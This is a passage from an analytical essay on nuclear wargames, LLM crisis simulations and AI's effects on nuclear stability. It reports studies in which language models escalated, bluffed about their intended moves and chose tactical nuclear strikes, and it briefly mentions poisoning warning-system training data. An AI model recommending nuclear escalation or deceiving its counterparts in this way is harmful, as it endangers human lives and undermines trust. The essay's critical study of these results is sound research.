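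Matthew Cancian, one of the games' designers, argues in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) that the United States should not enlarge its arsenal, because its advantage of about 1,550 warheads to 840 did not influence the Chinese teams' choices. But the researchers never varied the size of the American arsenal, so they relied on what players said about it, which is weaker evidence than a comparison between games with larger and smaller arsenals would have been.

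The games are also relevant to the debate over the American nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missile, whose supporters fear that a president would lack a proportionate reply to a small nuclear attack. No American team thought it lacked suitable weapons. Supporters could answer that deterrence depends on what Chinese leaders believe. Cancian and colleagues accept that non-Chinese players could not reproduce a change in Chinese attitudes to nuclear use.

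Other exercises on Taiwan reached different conclusions. In the 15 CSIS games, conventional attacks on mainland China never provoked a nuclear response, so Cancian and colleagues suggest that American war plans could accept more risk there. In one of two exercises run by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), the Chinese team used a low-yield nuclear weapon against Guam after American attacks on the mainland. The CSIS result does not rule out such a response. About ten of its games permitted attacks on the mainland, and if each had carried a 20 percent risk of a nuclear response, there would still have been about an 11 percent chance of seeing none.

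The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank that favours a larger nuclear arsenal, concluded from an exercise with 15 participants that the two sides could keep a nuclear war over Taiwan below the level of an all-out exchange, and that the United States would run short of smaller nuclear weapons. Chinese teams used nuclear weapons to avoid defeat in seven of the CSIS games, and three of those games ended in general nuclear war, which suggests that limiting a nuclear war is possible but far from assured. No American team in the CSIS games thought it lacked smaller nuclear weapons. Because the two studies conflict on this point, a government should not base its purchases on either one alone.

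### Low-yield weapons in an online game

*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) tested whether low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely. Its online game, SIGNAL, had 1,275 players, recruited partly through a Berkeley laboratory and partly through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In each game, three players ran imaginary countries and competed over five rounds to gather resources, build towns and bases, and hold territory. Two of the three had nuclear weapons.

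In 209 games, these two players had only high-yield weapons, each of which destroyed six spaces on the map. In another 216, they also had low-yield weapons that destroyed one space and weapons that disabled infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. Players used nuclear weapons in about 73 percent of the games in each group.

The match is inconclusive. Given the margin of error in Reddie and Goldblum's estimate, the extra weapons could have changed the rate to anything between about 64 and 81 percent, so either side of the debate over low-yield weapons could still be right.

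Some players may have exploited the end of the game, when an opponent had little chance to retaliate. Excluding the final round, the rate of nuclear use was about 61 percent with only high-yield weapons and 66 percent with the extra weapons. This difference was also too small to rule out chance.

Reddie and Goldblum gave 208 people similar choices in a survey, and the extra weapons had a large effect. About 33 percent of respondents with only high-yield weapons recommended nuclear use, compared with 64 percent of those with more options. Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, and the effect was smaller when the researchers counted only each respondent's highest-ranked choices. Surveys may therefore exaggerate how much a new weapon would tempt a government. Governments should be especially careful with polls that let people approve one option without giving up another.

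### Comparing the games

The frequency of nuclear use differed enormously:

| Games | Players | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Pauly's archive | Cold War officials and officers | Players reluctant |
| Schneider and colleagues | 580 people of mixed background, in cabinets | No teams in the milder crisis, 9% in the more severe one |
| CSIS and MIT | 85 experts, as military commanders | By Chinese teams facing defeat in 7 of 15 games, and by one American team |
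| SIGNAL | 1,275 people, many recruited online | About 73% of games |

These figures cannot serve as estimates of the real risk. In SIGNAL, a nuclear weapon was one of several cards that a player could use to win points. The CSIS organisers told the players, who were commanders, to leave moral and political questions to their leaders, and those leaders refused nothing. Cancian and colleagues warn against reading a probability into their results.

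Teams that represent a whole government were reluctant to use nuclear weapons both in the Cold War records and in the games of Schneider and colleagues, whose players were much more varied. The researchers explain this reluctance differently. Schneider and colleagues credit a strong nuclear taboo, while the players in Pauly's Cold War records talked mostly about retaliation and military usefulness. Some comments that Schneider and colleagues quote, such as a wish to avoid "catastrophic losses and deaths", fit either explanation.

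Low-yield weapons made no clear difference to nuclear use in SIGNAL, and China's access to them mattered only marginally in the very different CSIS games. CNAS, however, found that a larger and more varied arsenal gave its Chinese teams more ways to make threats. Teams' reasons for using nuclear weapons also varied by game. The Chinese teams that used them in the CSIS games were losing a conventional war, while the teams that used them in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* had an advantage over the enemy's NC3.

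Players in a nuclear wargame are not deciding whether millions of real people will die, as a president would be. They may be bolder because nobody is hurt, or more cautious because colleagues are watching, and researchers cannot easily tell which effect is stronger. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had taken part in Schelling's games a few months before the Cuban missile crisis, said during the crisis that it showed how realistic the games were. His comment suggests that games can reproduce the arguments among advisers, though he did not have to make the president's decision himself.

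Designers' assumptions are harder to correct than an unrepresentative group of players, because rerunning a game repeats the assumptions. *Politically unthinkable*, an article on the American debates about a Soviet first strike, calls for scenarios to include the political obstacles to using nuclear weapons. The CSIS team deliberately left out most of these so that it could study the military reasons for nuclear use. A government could test how much the omission matters by running the same war with players in the role of president and comparing how many requests for nuclear use they refuse.

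Small samples are less of a problem when organisers are looking for possibilities. Cancian writes that the games' escalation to global nuclear war surprised even their designers. Schneider and colleagues let players write their own plans, so one team could order its commanders to answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons, whereas SIGNAL offered only a fixed set of cards. That single plan does not show how often governments would give such an order, but it gives officials a reason to check whether their own rules for delegating launch authority would allow it.

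## Nuclear crises simulated with AI models

CSIS and MIT needed 85 experts to play 15 games about Taiwan. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play hundreds of games in a few hours. Researchers can therefore run many more experiments that change one condition at a time, such as the one by Schneider and colleagues, which took 580 people. They can also give every simulated player the same background and information.

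Repeating a simulation makes its result more precise but not more accurate. In an essay for War on the Rocks, League and Dawson (2026) compare a model's built-in tendencies to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which makes the weight wrong however many times the butcher weighs the steak. Researchers can detect such a tendency only by comparing the model with something else, such as other models or people.

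### Early studies

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade deals to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models and ran each one ten times from each of three starting points. All five models escalated at first, even when no country had provoked another, and none significantly de-escalated later.

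Nuclear attacks were rare for every model except GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one, and nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 percent or less of the actions GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 took. For GPT-4-Base, the share was about 7 percent, and it explained one attack by writing, "We have it! Let's use it."

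*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's models with 214 national security experts in a wargame that had no nuclear options. The experts formed 48 teams and advised a US president during a confrontation with Chinese boats near the Taiwan Strait, and the models simulated teams of the same kind. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the newer models were not better substitutes for people.

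The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the models that players had to argue their way to a decision. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the choices, so a researcher could not have used these models to study how a leader's character affects a crisis.

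### Payne's tournament

In the best-known study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London matched GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

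Each turn, a model assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgment, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced what it would do and chose what it would actually do, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, picking from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. At nuclear levels, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing a model's choice with a more violent one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

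Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games (20 of 21) and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. Accounts of the study disagree on some figures. Panda and Reddie write that at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling, such as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, in 95 percent of games, but at least one side did so in every game and both sides did in 95 percent. Payne's blog post about the study, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), says that opponents backed down 25 percent of the time after tactical nuclear use. In the paper, that figure covers all nuclear moves, including signals, and the figure for tactical use alone is 18 percent. An appendix that uses a different count gives 14 percent (4 of 28 cases).

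The 95 percent figure may be slightly too high. Payne ranked the options and counted everything from "limited nuclear use" upwards as nuclear use, but two of the higher options are threats, not strikes. He notes that models made such threats three times before either side had used a nuclear weapon, so the figure may include a few games in which neither side ever used one.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
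|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is based on three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but twice chose a lower level that the accident rule raised to the maximum.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline, where the side holding more territory at the end won. Payne suggests that OpenAI had trained the model to avoid harm, and that certain defeat overrode this restraint. But the deadline games also had more alarming stories, including one in which losing meant the destruction of the regime. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

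No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Payne finds this puzzling, but his rules partly explain it. Whichever side chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and territory determined the winner. The instructions for several scenarios also warned that backing down would make allies defect or encourage other challengers. Gemini chose all-out war in a scenario whose instructions said that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the enemy could strike.

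### Fewer nuclear weapons in other set-ups

League and Dawson expected similar results but did not get them. Their models led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The models set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. In the first version, the models avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models avoided both war and demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models began using nuclear weapons. The researchers ran each version only a few times.

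Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. The researchers, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, had specialists write 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation in a crisis. In those, the model advised a named country and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use (the "nuclear-option rate") ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 percent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in 2 percent or more of its answers.

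The gap between 2 percent and Payne's 95 percent is smaller than it looks, because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers and Payne counted whole games. His games averaged about 16 turns, with two players choosing in each, or about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it. To reach 95 percent of games, the chance per choice would have to be about 9 percent, so Payne's models were still several times more likely to choose nuclear use, though not 50 times.

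Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once could not tell whether the model would give the same answer again.

The average nuclear-option rate also varied with the country the models advised. It was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in doctrine. In a sample of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those about China cited its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

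### Why the models escalate

One explanation is the models' training text. Rivera and colleagues suggested in 2024 that scholars of international relations write more about how countries escalate than about how they de-escalate. Panda and Reddie make the same argument about nuclear strategy, whose classic authors, such as Schelling and Kahn, analysed threats and resolve. Panda and Reddie think strategists should now write knowing that AI models will learn from their work.

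Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested the effect of changing only the language of a simulation. A model advised a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons, and a nuclear launch guaranteed victory without risk. The instructions did not mention civilians or morality. When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese.

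Touchent then kept the English prompt and told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93 percent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 percent when reasoning in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned human lives and moral consequences. Touchent thinks the memory of the atomic bombings in Japanese writing may explain the difference.

The memory of the bombings cannot be the whole explanation, because French also reduced Sonnet's launches to zero when the country was winning, and France has no such memory. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. The instruction to reason in English raised Sonnet's launch rate from 40 to 93 percent, although the language had not changed.

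League and Dawson's alternative explanation is that the goals researchers set cause the escalation. Their third version supports this, and the results for GPT-5.2, which three of the studies used, show how much the set-up matters:

| Study | Situation | Form of the answer | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Told to win against an opponent that cannot retaliate | A level from 0 to 10 | 93–100% of runs |
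| Payne, deadline games | Side with more territory at the deadline wins | One of 30 options each turn | 8 of 8 games |
| Payne, open-ended games | Rivals and allies watching, no deadline | One of 30 options each turn | 1 of 6 games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advising a named country in a crisis | One of five options | Under 2% of answers |

GPT-5.2's training text was the same in every case, so it alone cannot explain a range from under 2 percent to 100 percent. The text may still determine how a model responds to a given goal.

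The third possible cause is the menu of options. A third of Payne's 30 options involved nuclear weapons, and listing a nuclear strike suggests that it is a normal thing to consider. Jensen and colleagues tested their own menus by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. Models chose it in 19 percent of answers about escalation and in 14 of 24 about arms control. In all 14, they proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which the original list did not allow. However, if League and Dawson's models were still describing their moves freely in the third version, models can use nuclear weapons without a menu.

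Small changes to a model's instructions or settings can also affect how much it escalates. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of Rivera and colleagues' game with one small model. Asking it to write down ideas for de-escalation before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57 percent. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48 percent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But their result could also worry a government, because fewer than 50 added words more than halved the score, and other words could presumably raise it.

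### An experiment to separate the causes

League and Dawson say their few runs cannot show which explanation is right. Researchers could find out by varying all three causes in one experiment. Half the games would give one side an explicit goal of winning, and half would not. The models would choose moves from a menu in half the games and describe their moves freely in the other half.

To vary the training text, researchers could further train two copies of a publicly downloadable model, one on accounts of crises that ended peacefully and the other on the same amount of unrelated text. Combining the three conditions gives eight versions of the game. Judges would have to classify the free-form descriptions without knowing which version they were reading, because differences in scoring could otherwise look like differences in behaviour.

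If an explicit goal raised nuclear use from 50 to 60 percent of games, researchers would need about 390 games with the goal and 390 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. If they tested every combination of goal, menu and training text, each game would provide evidence about all three causes, so about 100 games of each of the eight versions, or 800 in all, would be enough. Finding out whether two causes reinforce each other by the same ten points would take about four times as many games. Models can play that many games cheaply, but no published study has done this.

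### Models and leaders

Panda and Reddie would object that even a perfect version of this experiment would explain only the models. They call it a "category error" to treat games between models as wargames, because wargames are meant to study human judgment under pressure, not to search for the best move. A model's account of its moves may also be less informative than a human player's, because its stated reasons may not have produced its choice. Payne made his models write their reasoning before they acted, but he accepts that this does not settle the problem.

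Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that people forget things, hold grudges and care about surviving. She also thinks models draw on too much information to stand in for people, because even the best-informed expert has far less. Lamparth and colleagues' simulated teams behaved similarly whether or not their members were pacifists, which supports the sceptics, although those models are now old.

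League and Dawson reply that people and AI systems will probably make future strategic decisions together, so it is worth studying how models behave in a crisis. This is a good reason to test models that might advise a government, but Payne's 95 percent is still not an estimate of what presidents would do. Studying how people and models decide together requires putting both in the same game.

Payne writes that simulations will be useful for strategy only if researchers calibrate them against human behaviour. They could start with the game that Schneider and colleagues played with 115 human teams, and check whether models also become more likely to use nuclear weapons when they can disable the enemy's NC3. But the published results might be in a model's training data, so an unpublished game would be a better test. Even a model that passed would only have been shown to behave like players in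 a game, since no one has data on how leaders behave in a nuclear war.

### Exploring paths to nuclear use

Some analysts want to use AI models to find ways a crisis could escalate, without treating the results as predictions. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay describes running hundreds of simulations of a war over Taiwan in 2030 and of a war between the United States, China and Russia in 2035. A side usually turned to nuclear weapons when it was about to lose the conventional war in a region, not when its survival was at stake. Nuclear use usually remained limited, and few games ended in a clear victory.

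Keay says that tabletop exercises with people led him to similar conclusions. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he had given the model a collection of texts that included lessons from wargames. In the CSIS games, Chinese teams also used nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. If the model's texts included that result, reproducing it adds no new evidence about China.

In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation wants the Pentagon to use models of Chinese decision-making to estimate how Beijing would respond to American strikes. In his invented example, the United States destroys a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, 20 percent of no response, 10 percent of a nuclear attack on Guam and 2 percent of one on Hawaii. Commanders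 would treat these figures as one input among several, and people would make the decision.

Peters argues that if models can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use them. It is hard to test whether they can. AI forecasters have matched professionals on questions that resolve within months, but nobody can score a forecast of China's response to an attack that has never happened. The 10 percent figure would also look more reliable than it was, since Jensen and colleagues' models often changed their answers when asked the same question again. President Obama's complaint about probabilities that disguised uncertainty would apply here too.

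Keay's more modest purpose is easier to test. Specialists could first list every way they can think of for a particular crisis to become nuclear, and a model would then produce its own list. Other specialists would judge how plausible each path was, without knowing which list was which. If the model found plausible paths that the first group had missed, it would have helped with the limit on imagination that Schelling described, and nobody would have to trust its probabilities.

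### When AI writes the scenarios

AI can also help with wargames that have human players. Panda and Reddie favour using it to draft scenarios, work out the results of moves and record what happens, as do League and Dawson. Planners could then get many more scenarios than they have time to write themselves.

Generating more scenarios does not necessarily make planning more imaginative. Because of the unpacking effect, a detailed story may seem more probable than it should, and a model can produce convincing detail in seconds. Officials who read dozens of stories in which a blockade of Taiwan ends in nuclear war may come to see that ending as normal. They may also mistake a fluent story for a forecast. Asking several models would not necessarily help, because developers train them on much of the same text, and their agreement may reflect a shared bias.

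The danger would be greater in a real crisis. If a rival moved its mobile missiles out of their bases, it might be preparing an attack, protecting the missiles from one, or holding an exercise. Software that wrote a detailed attack scenario could make officials stop considering the other two explanations. If both governments used such software, each might raise its alert level because it predicted a move by the other, and each alert would then seem to confirm the other side's prediction.

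The same tools could have the opposite effect if officials asked for the most innocent explanation as well as the most threatening one. Researchers could measure which effect is stronger by giving generated scenarios to only some officials and comparing how many explanations each group considers. Until then, officials could take the simple precaution of writing down their own explanations before they see the model's, as the Carnegie Endowment's forecasters did with their probabilities.

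## How AI could change nuclear risk

Payne's models led whole countries, a job that governments are unlikely to give to AI. Officials and researchers discuss narrower uses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 roundtable whose participants identified eight uses in the nuclear enterprise, from predicting when equipment will need repair to advising the president. The participants thought the risks varied greatly between uses.

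There is almost no direct evidence about these risks. Horowitz (2026), a political scientist and former Pentagon official, finds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about them, because armed forces have barely begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems. Horowitz and other researchers therefore reason from psychology, computer science and the history of older weapons.

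### Warning of an attack

Early-warning officers have to distinguish a missile launch from sunlight on clouds or a computer fault. Machine-learning software could compare readings from many sensors faster than people can. Messmer (2025) writes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that this could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, goes further in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*: he wants AI used throughout nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), as long as the president alone decides whether to launch.

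AI could be destabilising partly because developers have no recordings of real nuclear attacks. They would have to train the software on simulated ones, and an actual crisis might look different. Messmer adds that it is hard to trace how a neural network reached its conclusion, because this kind of software learns its own patterns instead of following written rules. An officer with only a few minutes to decide would struggle to challenge that conclusion. An enemy or a third party might also feed the software false signals.

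Automation bias may also lead officers to stop checking. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which volunteers monitored a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that it did not report and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

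A more accurate warning system can increase the risk that a false alarm reaches the president if officers trust the system too much. Suppose an old system produces ten false alarms in a decade and officers catch 99 percent of them. On average, 0.1 false alarms per decade reach the president as a real attack. A new system produces only one false alarm in a decade, but officers trust it more and would catch only 80 percent of its errors, so the average doubles to 0.2. If they still caught 99 percent, the average would fall to 0.01.

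Horowitz expects trust in AI to pass through three stages. At first people trust a new technology too much, which he considers the most dangerous stage. Then, perhaps after accidents, they trust it too little, and armed forces may reject software that would have identified a false alarm. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance. Warning officers may have trouble reaching this last stage, however, because without a real attack they can learn how often the software raises false alarms but not how often it would miss an attack.

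Faster warning also helps only if leaders use the extra minutes to think. At the roundtable, one panelist argued that slowness can calm a crisis, because diplomacy and other human channels take time. Armed forces that adopt AI to act faster may use up the time that faster warning saves.

New weapons could also shorten the time leaders have to decide. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says that missiles that glide and manoeuvre towards their targets could cut that time to under ten minutes. But infrared satellites can still see the rocket that launches a glider, so leaders would mainly lose the later confirmation from ground radars and a clear idea of the target. A glider with no modern AI on board would have much the same effect.

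### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Second-strike forces survive mostly by hiding, in the ocean or on the roads of a large country. To destroy a mobile missile launcher, an attacker has to find it, track it, pass its position to a weapon and hit it before it moves. AI could help most with the first two steps, by combining images, radar and intercepted signals. The forum post *AI and ISR* reports an argument that a moderate number of radar satellites could watch most of the likely deployment areas almost continuously.

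The remaining steps are harder to speed up. If a launcher drives off at 60 kilometres an hour when an attacker fires a weapon that takes half an hour to arrive, it could end up anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would shrink that area, as would a weapon that could change course in flight, but Horowitz doubts that an attacker would trust such a chain of steps to work everywhere at once.

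AI could help navies detect the faint signals of submarines, and navies could place sensors where submarines have to pass, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Horowitz objects that underwater drones are small, have little power and cannot easily communicate. Watching even British or Chinese submarines, which have to use known passages, would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve along with AI.

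*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, gives an example in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. Scientists would then make a century's worth of progress by 2040. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class missile submarines, and before the last one went on its first patrol, the science of undersea sensing would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's life. The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and a navy would still have to build and deploy the sensors, but the example shows how much a decision about submarines depends on a forecast about AI.

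Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes the main argument on the other side in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, explains Geist's two reasons why computers cannot be relied on to lift the fog of war. The first is that data may be wrong because of faulty sensors or enemy deception. An analyst needs a theory about the enemy to decide which data to ignore, and more data of the same doubtful quality cannot supply one.

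The second reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how much more work a problem takes as it grows. Many different situations could produce the same sensor readings. If twenty sonar contacts might come from any of twenty vessels, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair them one to one. Good algorithms do not have to check them all, but in the worst cases the work grows with the data faster than anyone can add computing power. But Lin points out that real battlefields may seldom produce the worst cases, and that an approximate answer often takes far less work than an exact one.

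An attacker who wants to disarm a nuclear state may need near-perfect accuracy. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each. Five would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be 0.6 percent. That chance rises to 37 percent if the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, and to 90 percent at 99.9 percent. If the country then adds 400 decoys that sensors cannot tell from launchers, the attacker has to hit five times as many targets.

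Lin also praises Geist for the important point, omitted from most analyses, that the hunted side will respond. When radar exposed bombers, air forces flew lower and used jamming and clouds of metal strips. When defences threatened ballistic missiles, governments put several warheads on each one. A country also knows its own submarines better than its enemies do and can test countermeasures on them. Geist expects AI to help the hider more than the hunter. Another review, Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes what Geist calls "fog-of-war machines", which combine faked radio traffic, doctored images and objects that fool image-recognition software.

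Deception carries a risk that may weaken Geist's case. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* interprets his work as showing how deterrence could survive AI. But a country that blinds the sensors tracking its submarines may also blind its enemy's early-warning sensors, and the enemy could take this as the start of a first strike. Insight Turkey's reviewer also notes that Geist says little about regions such as South Asia, where countries have smaller arsenals and less money for countermeasures.

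Efforts to find a rival's nuclear forces can be dangerous well before they succeed, because a government that suspects its forces can be found may put them on higher alert or plan to launch on warning. It may not be able to check whether it is right, since neither side discloses what its sensors can do.

### Automated and delegated launch

The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, because it feared losing its leaders in a first strike. Accounts differ about how the system worked and whether the Soviet military ever fully deployed it. According to most accounts, as Horowitz summarises them, it would detect a nuclear attack and then try to reach the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order to launch. On this account, people still carried out the last step, and the system used no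 machine learning.

A system like Perimeter can be stabilising, because a leader who expects retaliation to follow even if he dies has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. It can also fail in a way that a cautious leader cannot correct. It depends on two signs, an apparent attack and silence from the leadership. A sensor error combined with a communications failure could produce both, and a cyberattack might cause the silence.

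AI Frontiers argues that governments will not let AI decide on nuclear war, because politicians do not like to surrender important decisions, no training data exists, and the United States and China have both said that humans should keep control. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The study is weak evidence because it covered published requests, and the military would be unlikely to publish one for a nuclear command system.

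Horowitz is less confident about vulnerable states. He argues that the more a government trusts its second-strike forces, the less reason it has to take risks with AI. North Korea or Pakistan might therefore find automation more tempting than the United States does. The wargame by Schneider and colleagues gives this idea some support, since many teams whose nuclear command was vulnerable to cyberattack tried to automate or delegate launches. If Horowitz is right, better submarine detection could lead to delegated launch.

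Dictators may also want AI because they often distrust their own soldiers. Horowitz suggests that they might prefer machines that a few loyal people can control. According to AI Frontiers, dictators are especially unwilling to give up decisions. Both could be true if a dictator kept the launch decision for himself and used AI to replace the officers who pass on warnings and carry out orders. He could then truthfully claim that a human was in control, although he would have removed people like Petrov and Arkhipov.

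In 2018 President Vladimir Putin described Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. An uncrewed weapon that can stay at sea for years might reassure a country with few submarines that it could retaliate. But there would be no crew to notice that an order made no sense, and losing the weapon or having it malfunction would be a nuclear accident.

### Cyberattack and disinformation

Governments already combine cyberattacks with conventional force. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities and its January 2026 operation against Venezuela. AI could make it easier to find flaws in an enemy's networks. Attackers might also corrupt a warning system's training data so that it misses one kind of launch or raises an alarm at something harmless.

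Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own systems, which the Federation of American Scientists lists among the lower-risk uses of AI. Whether AI makes nuclear command safer would then depend on who finds a flaw first and how quickly the owner can repair it. Repairs may be slow because the system has to work at every moment and engineers have to test it thoroughly after each change.

AI-generated disinformation could raise nuclear risk by misleading leaders and the public. AI Frontiers reports that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online and shared them. During a crisis, a fake video of missiles leaving their base could increase demands for action before experts had examined it. The reported cases involved public statements, not orders to nuclear forces, and governments can check such images against satellites and other sources. Too much distrust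 may be as dangerous, because a leader who distrusts every recording might also distrust a genuine message of reassurance from an enemy.

The people around a leader affect how well he can tell true reports from false ones. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, argues that leaders who hold power personally tend to choose advisers for loyalty. Few of those advisers would understand the limits of an AI system, and fewer would tell the leader that he had misjudged it.

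### A decisive lead in AI

Some analysts fear that AI could lead to war before anyone connects it to nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that a state on the verge of building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would threaten its rivals so badly that they might attack first. They propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each great power could sabotage the others' most dangerous AI projects, and none would try to dominate because each knew this.

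The nuclear danger is that a superior AI might remove a rival's ability to retaliate. Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, says one way to do this would be a "splendid first strike" that destroys the rival's whole arsenal, which would require locating every submarine and mobile launcher. The difficulty of finding them therefore also casts doubt on the idea of a decisive lead, unless the AI makes them easier to find.

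Pruet and colleagues show that the pressure to attack depends on how AI improves. The weaker state loses little by waiting if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but waiting may leave it permanently inferior if they arrive abruptly. For example, a weaker state might expect to lose 20 units through retaliation if it sabotaged its rival, and 100 if it fell permanently behind. If sabotage were certain to work, it would be worthwhile whenever the state thought its rival had more than a 20 percent chance of a decisive lead. If falling behind meant losing only 10 units, sabotage would never be worthwhile.

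The same calculation shows a weakness in the malfunction strategy, because sabotage may only delay a project. If sabotage halved the chance of a decisive lead instead of removing it, the threshold would rise to 40 percent. The threat of sabotage also works best against projects that rivals can see, and Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI could make major discoveries inside a data centre with almost no outward sign. A state that could not observe its rival's progress might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. An attack on a data centre would also be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power.

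Others doubt that a technical lead would be decisive. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well militaries absorb it. Horowitz likewise thinks technology is less than half of what matters. But leaders act on what they believe, and AI Frontiers notes that many of them describe AI as a race in which the loser can never catch up. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Americans called it a "Sputnik moment", although it gave China no known military advantage.

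### How far forecasts of AI diverge

The urgency of all these dangers depends partly on how soon AI matches people at most work, a level that researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed the forecasts for RAND, with AI models drafting most of the text and the researchers checking it. These are some of the central estimates:

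| Forecast | Event | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers, 2022 and 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| The same surveys | Full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 |
| Metaculus, 2020 and early 2026 | AGI, with a lower bar than many definitions | About 2070 | About 2033 |
| Model based on computing power, 2020 and later updates | AI with very large economic effects | About 2050 | About 2030 |

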